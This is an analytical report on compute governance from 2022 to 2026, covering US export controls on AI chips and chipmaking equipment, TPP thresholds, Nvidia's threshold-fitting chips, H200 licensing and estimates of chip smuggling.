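# Visibility, Allocation and Enforcement in Actual Compute Policies, 2022 to 2025

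## The three functions and how to sort a policy by them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, working together in a large data centre. Some developers own their chips, but most rent them from a cloud company. Governments have used this hardware to influence AI since at least 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Later measures, some of which never took effect, included requirements to report very large models to a government, public computers for researchers, and limits on how many chips a country could import. Such uses of compute to influence AI are usually called compute governance.

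Regulators like hardware mainly because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a description of an algorithm can easily copy it. But a chip sits in one place, draws power, and can serve only one user at a time, and engineers can measure its speed.

Very few companies design or make these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use. Nvidia does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, and in 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the finest production processes, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those. These figures come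 from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and date from 2020 to 2023, so the shares may have changed. The barrier to entry is more durable, because the lithography machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore cover most of the world's supply of new chips. It covers much less of how the chips are used, since a record of who bought a chip does not show who is renting it or what they are running on it.

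### The 2024 scheme

Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research non-profit), Cambridge and elsewhere divided what governments can do with compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. They offered four policy ideas for each but did not endorse them all.

Visibility is the ability to understand how actors develop, use and deploy AI, and which of them matter most at the frontier. One proposal is an international chip registry, a ledger to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Auditors could check it for missing chips. Each chip would need a physical identifier, and in 2024 nobody had settled how to add one cheaply without compromising the chip.

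Allocation is the ability to steer AI by changing how much capability different actors and projects have. The most ambitious example in the paper is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell or lease them at a pace they chose. If the reserve judged that AI was moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it might fill half of each recent order and hold back the other half for at least six months. The drawbacks listed in the paper are higher chip prices, a very large initial outlay, stock that loses value as hardware improves, and a great deal of power for whoever runs the reserve.

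Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations. The original paper suggested modifying chips to exchange data at full speed with a pre-authorised group of other chips, but only slowly with anything outside the group, so that no buyer could assemble the huge clusters that frontier training needs. The paper called this whole family of mechanisms "highly speculative", and no such chips existed a month later when *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) restated the proposal.

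The paper's definition of enforcement is broad enough to include fines and prosecutions. A narrower definition works better for classifying compute policies, where enforcement means withholding or restricting compute to uphold a rule. Catching and punishing people who break an existing rule is policing, which can accompany any of the three functions. For example, a government can fine a company for smuggling chips or for failing to file a report.

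Sastry and colleagues knew of no standard taxonomy and developed theirs by trial and error, rather than from a theory, while organising a collection of proposed mechanisms. They took the emphasis on visibility and enforcement from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage commons such as fisheries and irrigation systems without exhausting them. The emphasis on allocation came from differential technological development, the principle that society should try to get risk-reducing technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. These starting points are fairly different. Ostrom's commons have rules that people might break, but a government can allocate computing time even when nobody has done anything wrong or is likely to.

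The paper also acknowledges that the categories overlap. A regulator that withholds compute from a developer for violating a norm is using allocation for enforcement. Visibility supports both allocation and enforcement, since a regulator needs information to tell whether chips are going where it intended and whether anyone is breaking the rules.

### Sorting a measure

Because of that overlap, sorting real policies requires a further rule, and the most workable one is to classify each measure by what it makes someone do. A duty to report chips or models, or to identify customers, is visibility. A quota, a priority or a grant is allocation. A ban is enforcement, and so is a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. Stated purposes are a poor guide, because "national security" would fit any of the three.

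Many measures have a main function and a secondary one. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The main function is still enforcement, because sellers need a licence and an application without the required certifications falls back to presumed denial. But the policy also sets a quota, since a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It also imposes a duty to identify, since applicants must list remote users based in China and seven other places. The label depends partly on practice, too. If BIS approved nearly every application, the 50 per cent cap would be the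 actual constraint, and allocation would be the better description.

Export bans are hard to sort because they can serve two functions. When the United States stops companies from selling AI chips to China, it withholds compute and also changes how the world's compute is divided among countries. Sastry and colleagues put export controls under both allocation and enforcement. Under allocation, they briefly cite US export controls as an existing instance of "negative redistribution", meaning policies that make it harder for particular countries to acquire compute. Under enforcement, they call the controls "arguably (at least partially)" an example of blocking chips to likely or past rule-breakers. They also consider enforcing the controls through the hardware itself. Each chip would carry a digital licence that the regulator renewed from time to time, and would slow down or stop working if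 the licence expired. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter account by some of the same authors, including Heim and Anderljung, leans towards enforcement. It lists limits on access under both functions, but discusses the chip controls on China under enforcement.

A country-wide ban can reasonably be read as allocation, because enforcement implies a rule and somebody who might break it, while the ban also catches buyers who have done nothing. But Sastry and colleagues argue that governments target whole countries and organisations that they think pose an unacceptable risk of harmful use because they cannot reliably tell what exported chips are doing. On that account, a ban is a crude, preventive way of enforcing a rule about use.

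The stronger reason to class bans as enforcement is that they do not distribute anything. A ban sets one country's legal supply of a chip to zero and leaves the rest to be sold on the market, whereas a quota has to specify an amount and a grant has to specify a recipient. This report therefore classes bans as enforcement, with allocation among countries as their secondary function. Classing them as allocation instead could change the conclusion about which functions governments built.

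### What the rules count

Compute rules set their thresholds in three quantities. These are easy to confuse because all three count operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations.

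Cluster speed is the number of operations per second that a group of networked chips can perform as one machine. The same executive order set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters in a single data centre with fast internal links. A cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, assuming the chips ran at their theoretical peak throughout. Real training runs achieve only part of that peak and would take longer.

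Total processing performance, or TPP, measures the power of a single chip, and US export controls depend on it. The formula appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which is most of what an AI chip does. The formula includes a 2 to match manufacturers' datasheets, which conventionally count each multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input number. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

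The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, which is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

Multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on the precision at which a chip runs. BIS gives the example of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits, which both score 4,800. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest counts. The score must use the chip's speed on dense matrices. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip zeros, and using that figure would roughly double the H100's score.

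A second test covers smaller chips. It divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get a "performance density", and a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the same control if its density is at least 5.92. BIS replaced older, more complicated criteria with these tests in October 2023, through the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

BIS now applies TPP to whole data centres as well. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a November 2026 rule on chip exports. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order works out at roughly 101,000 H100s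 running at 16 bits. The licence requirement therefore starts at less than a hundredth of the size at which the reporting duty did, so thresholds for different functions have to be converted before they can be compared.

### How US rules take effect and lapse

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, maintains the list of controlled items and handles licence applications, which other agencies also review. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, Commerce alone investigates civil and criminal violations of the export control statute and regulations and takes enforcement action against them. BIS does not always draft its own rules. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

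American compute policy comes in several legal forms. Congress passes statutes, such as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers. A president can issue an executive order instructing agencies to act, and a later president can revoke it. Agencies write regulations under powers granted by a statute or an order. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, which is not binding, then considers public comments and issues a final rule with an effective date.

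BIS can skip most of this for export controls, because the 2018 act exempts them from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. It often uses an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has answered any comments. The November 2026 rule went on public display on 16 November, took effect on 19 November and was open for comment until 19 January 2027.

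A published rule may still have little practical effect. Some rules have a compliance date months after the effective date, and companies need not follow the new requirements until then. BIS can also stay, or temporarily suspend, a rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused for a year an interim final rule that had extended controls to affiliates of certain listed entities.

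The January 2025 diffusion framework, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, went through nearly every stage. Commerce issued it as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, with legal effect from 13 January and a main compliance date of 15 May. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that on 13 May BIS announced it would rescind the rule and would tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the regulations after the announcement, and companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission counted as a rule. BIS formally removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement.

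## Export bans on AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the rule that most later compute policy extends or reacts to. It restricted China's access to AI chips, supercomputers built from them, and the equipment and expertise China needed to make such chips itself. BIS had restricted individual companies' sales of particular AI chips in the preceding months, and the October rule applied similar limits to every seller. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, mostly to close gaps that companies had found. The Trump administration restricted a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025, relented within months, and in January 2026 opened the way for sales of a much stronger one.

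### What the October 2022 rule restricted

Exporters now needed a licence to send China any chip above a performance threshold, or any computer containing one. They also needed a licence for other items, including slower chips, if they knew the items were going into a Chinese supercomputer. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, a supercomputer was a machine exceeding 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64-bit precision, or 200 quadrillion at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The supercomputer rule covered buyers who might otherwise have built a large machine from chips below the threshold.

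The other half of the rule concerned manufacturing. BIS added certain chipmaking machines to its list of controlled items. It also required a licence for items going to any Chinese plant that made advanced chips, even if the items were not on the list. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), defines such a plant by its products:

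- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how finely the circuits repeat, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more

Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. BIS would decide case by case for multinationals' plants in China, which was important to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

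A separate control required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping to develop or make chips at advanced Chinese plants, even if none of the equipment was American. BIS based it on an older prohibition against supporting weapons of mass destruction, arguing in the Federal Register that there was a "significant possibility" of a link to such weapons at these plants. In October 2023, BIS clarified that making or authorising a delivery counted as support, while clerical work did not. One commenter pointed out that Americans could give up their nationality and continue the work. BIS replied that it highly discouraged this but had no authority over immigration.

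The equipment controls took effect on the day BIS announced them, the limits on US persons five days later, and the chip controls two weeks after the announcement. Companies complained about the speed. BIS answered in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile supercomputer parts. This is a fairly good argument in the case of a ban, since advance notice mostly gives buyers a reason to hurry. But moving so quickly meant that BIS had to correct the rule afterwards. It received 43 responsive comments on 78 topics, some from companies that could not tell what the rule covered.

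### How the controls reach goods made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so they could go to China without entering the United States, and an ordinary export control would not cover them. BIS therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction. Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) explains that the rule covers an item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers goods from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.

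An exporter has to check both how an item was made and where it is going. Advanced chips almost always meet the production test, because the leading plants all use American machines and most designers use American software, so the destination usually determines whether a chip needs a licence. Under the October 2022 rule, an H100 going from TSMC's plant to Shenzhen needed an American licence, and the same chip going to Frankfurt did not.

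BIS used a version of this rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020. In 2022 it wrote new versions for advanced chips and supercomputers, and extended the rule to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. In 2023 it extended the chip version to several dozen countries beyond China. The chip version now applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope when it removed most of the diffusion framework in November 2026.

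The rule is harder to apply to chipmaking machines, because the companies that build them are often foreign and answer to their own governments. The Netherlands had withheld permission for ASML to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that this should in principle prevent China from producing chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes. But ASML could still sell China its older deep ultraviolet machines, which can print fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer exposes each layer several times.

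In the months after October 2022, the United States worked to persuade its allies to restrict more exports. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for more advanced deep ultraviolet machines that September, and added two older models a year later. Neither government named China in its rules. European export controls remain mostly national. CSIS expected the European Commission's bid for export control powers over key technologies to progress slowly, because all 27 member states would have to agree.

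In December 2024, BIS issued a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. In effect, it gave up direct control over toolmakers in those countries and relied on their governments to keep similar restrictions in place. The rule applied to toolmakers in other countries, such as South Korea and Singapore.

### Three chips against two sets of thresholds

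Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists both figures. BIS included the transfer rate because developers split a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results and sit idle much of the time if their links are slow.

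Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, just failed this test. The hardware site TweakTown gives its speed as 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second on sparse matrices. The dense speed, which counts for the score, is half of that:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It was therefore 4 per cent over one limit and level with the other.

Nvidia then produced the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic performance but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Its TPP was still 4,992, but it needed no licence because it was under the transfer limit. Nvidia openly said it had designed the chip to fit the rule, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it met the government's "clear test for reduced export control", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. Production had begun in the third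 quarter of 2022, before the rule was public, presumably because Nvidia already knew the limits from BIS's earlier restrictions on its sales. Nvidia adjusted the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which kept a TPP of 15,824.

In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that chips outside the 2022 control "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the transfer-rate criterion. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. This covered both the A800 and the H800. Some news reports had put the A800 at only 70 per cent of the A100's speed, which would give a TPP of about 3,500, but even that would have brought it within the new rule's lower tier.

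The lower tier also depends on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre, which BIS added because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together. The rule covers a data-centre chip below 4,800 if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

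A chip with a TPP of 1,600 avoids the controls only if its designer spreads it over more than 500 square millimetres, which wastes a lot of expensive silicon. At a TPP of 2,400, the area would have to exceed 1,500 square millimetres. A lithography machine can print a single chip of only about 858 square millimetres, so in practice no chip made in one piece can avoid the controls at a TPP of 2,400 or more.

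Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under that ceiling. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of about 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and the density is under 3.2. Nvidia met both limits by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity of a full-sized die from the H100's generation, which lowers both TPP and density. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

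| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has faster links to other chips than the A100 and faster memory than the H100, but neither counts towards TPP. The omission matters more for inference, the running of a finished model, than for training, because during inference the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. A TPP threshold therefore understates how useful the H20 is to a company serving a chatbot to millions of people.

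Sellers could send lower-tier chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. BIS also excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so that the rule would not cover more and more gaming hardware as performance improved.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, because BIS had read credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS generally applied a presumption of approval to these countries, but a presumption of denial to any buyer with a Chinese parent company. The November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China.

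### Memory, listed firms and foundries

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component that nearly every leading AI chip needs. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted next to the processor. Huawei could design a processor and have it made in China, but no Chinese company could yet supply this memory in quantity. The main producers were SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover the Korean firms.

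The same package, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the equipment controls. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It added restrictions on foreign-made goods for sixteen listed organisations, nine of them newly listed. It removed three companies from the list of validated end users, who can receive certain goods without individual licences. The rules took effect on 2 December, though companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of them.

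The foundry rule of January 2025 addressed BIS's concern that some chip designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and purpose, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs and does not necessarily know what a chip is for or how fast it will run. In late 2024, analysts found TSMC silicon in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC could not lawfully make such chips for Huawei.

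BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip, and needs a licence to export it unless it can rebut the presumption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the rule also binds the companies that assemble, package and test chips. The two main grounds for rebuttal are that BIS has approved or authorised the designer, and that the foundry or an approved packaging company has confirmed that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). A transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP, but the packaging company can check it without trusting the customer.

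Some of these duties give BIS visibility. Foundries must vet designers that BIS has not yet approved and report to BIS on their orders. This small reporting system supports a ban and covers a stage of the supply chain where few companies operate. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

### The H20 and H200

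Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. On 9 April, BIS told Nvidia that the H20 now needed one, along with any other chip that matched its memory or link speeds. BIS did this without changing its thresholds, because it can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company directly. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

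The administration changed its mind in July and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The arrangement was legally weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications. Later in August, Nvidia reported that the government had not published a regulation to implement the payment.

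Nvidia sold very few H20s under it. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025. That month, *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, noted that the US government had approved the H20 for export only in limited quantities.

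On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's.

The January 2026 rule put the decision into effect. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, while the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies, which suggests that BIS set the TPP limit to fit the two products the president had named. Most of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above that limit. The B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia had hoped to sell to China, would have been more than twelve times as powerful as the H20, which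 implies a TPP above 28,000.

The fee became an import duty. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a proclamation of 14 January that put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The export rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment in the United States before export, and it keeps the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China, and the government can collect the duty when the chip enters, which avoids taxing an export, at least in form.

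Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that such sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Several of the licence conditions have more to do with protecting American buyers than with military use. The seller must certify that exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. The overseas customer must screen its own users and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

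Shipments of a product to China are capped at half of its American shipments, which turns the ban into something close to a quota, though one set as a ratio. If American customers had taken 400,000 H200s, China could receive up to 200,000. As American buyers move on to newer chips, the cap on H200s stops rising. The US government moved the policy further towards allocation by also choosing who could buy. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

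China's import restrictions seem to have limited H200 sales more than the cap or the list of approved buyers did. Beijing imposed them as part of its effort to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. These similar amounts look like rationing by the Chinese government, though the reports do not establish that.

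Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reports the halt. The US policy from January still allowed some H200 sales to China at the end of November 2026, but Nvidia was making none.

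### What the bans did to Chinese compute

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calculates that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips produced in 2026. The ratio depends on whether one measures the performance of Nvidia's newest chips at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. IFP argued against selling the chips, and its scenario did not happen, because Nvidia exported chips to China and smugglers were also active. The estimate also excludes the chips China already had. Even with fairly large errors in the assumptions, though, the United States would still have an advantage.

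Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The stockpile in Hong Kong is three times as large, and each H200 is somewhat faster than Huawei's best processor at the time. Huawei has probably increased its output since then. But IFP expected even its peak production to fall well short of domestic demand, in which case American chips would add to China's total compute rather than just replace Chinese ones.

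It is much harder to say how much of this gap the bans caused. China was years behind in chipmaking before 2022 and would have produced fewer AI chips than Taiwan under any policy. The controls on equipment probably explain more of the current shortage than the controls on chips do, because they limit what China can manufacture for itself. CSIS concluded that the combined American and allied restrictions appeared to have a significant impact on China's chip industry. GAO records BIS's view that American subsidies and controls together make up the "most comprehensive and effective policy" for protecting national security, but this is of little help in measuring the controls' effect because BIS is responsible for them.

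Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to the American leaders in early 2025. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was legal to export until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the bans than it first appears. It mainly shows that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn. It also shows that a capable developer could build a strong model with a few thousand chips, and no export control is likely to stop a country the size of China from getting that many.

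A more serious objection is that the controls encourage the self-sufficiency they are supposed to prevent. Whitney (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that they accelerated Chinese efforts to replace American technology wherever possible and could damage American technological leadership. Huang made the commercial version of this argument for years. He told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the country (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

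The disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national semiconductor policy to 2014, eight years before the first of these rules. IFP predicted that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips whatever the United States did, and Beijing's decision to mostly keep out the H200 chips it was offered fits that prediction. Whitney's account can also explain the decision, since four years of American bans gave Beijing good reason not to rely on an American supplier. The decision does count against Huang's hope that legal sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

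The objection is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have no comparable foreign supplier outside American controls, but a plant that cannot buy an American etching machine may well find a Japanese or European one. A report posted on The Republic of Agora (November 2024), a website that republishes policy research, found that toolmakers in third countries had used the unilateral American controls to win new business in China. It recommended fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join multilateral ones.

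Supporters of the controls see the same gaps and want to close them. At a congressional hearing on loopholes in the equipment controls, McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, said the controls were among the most powerful tools available to American policymakers. The hearing covered subcomponents as well as complete machines, because a ban on complete machines is less effective if Chinese toolmakers can import the parts and build their own.

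## How the export bans were policed

The export bans ended most legal sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers had probably brought in several hundred thousand of them by the end of 2025. BIS was mainly responsible for policing the bans. It had fewer than 250 positions for the job in 2024 and very little information about a chip after its first sale.

### How many chips reached China unlawfully

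A year after the first ban, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled AI chips that year, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS 2023).

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000, far more than the previous estimate. They multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by each seller's likely yearly volume, taking both figures from news reports and treating both as uncertain. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they considered the sellers' figures unreliable. They estimated that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training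 compute China acquired in 2024.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one H100-equivalent, so the number of physical chips is lower, about 170,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025.

Epoch, a research group, combined two estimates to get its published figure. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, discounted the total for false allegations and shipments that may never have arrived, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated sales inside China, much as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got 700,000.

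The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that appears in recorded cases. Epoch considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible and used a median of 25 per cent. The recorded cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would be about 3 million at a 10 per cent detection rate and about 375,000 at 80 per cent, before any discount for false allegations.

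| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | – | Hundreds to low thousands of chips |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The later estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch used their method for half of its calculation. All three estimates rely heavily on the same few news investigations.

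If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute. They had about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China legally imported before the April 2025 restriction, but were only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Smuggling on this scale would have greatly weakened the bans while leaving China far short of unrestricted access.

### BIS's budget, staff and checks

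Export Enforcement, the investigative unit of BIS, polices every controlled export. Its convictions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 included those of people who had shipped firearms and aircraft parts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the 2024 baseline in the table below. The text of a 2025 House bill on congress.wiki gives the number of officers abroad that year. The later figures come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* and *FY27 BIS Budget* by Kessler (2026), the head of BIS.

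| | Earlier figure | FY2026 | Requested for FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $191m (FY2024) | $235m | $450m |
| Policing budget | $86m (FY2024) | $122m | $301m |
| Policing positions | 247 (FY2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 11 (2025) | 25 | 65 |

The rise in officers abroad may partly reflect different definitions, since the House bill counts "export control officers" and Kessler counts all enforcement officials overseas.

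Most of this growth came well after the bans. BIS did receive a large increase in 2022 and 2023, but GAO found that it went mostly to the controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains. By 2025, agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each. BIS asked for 473 policing positions for 2026 and got 299. That July, Kessler told Congress that the unit's resources were still "spread too thin".

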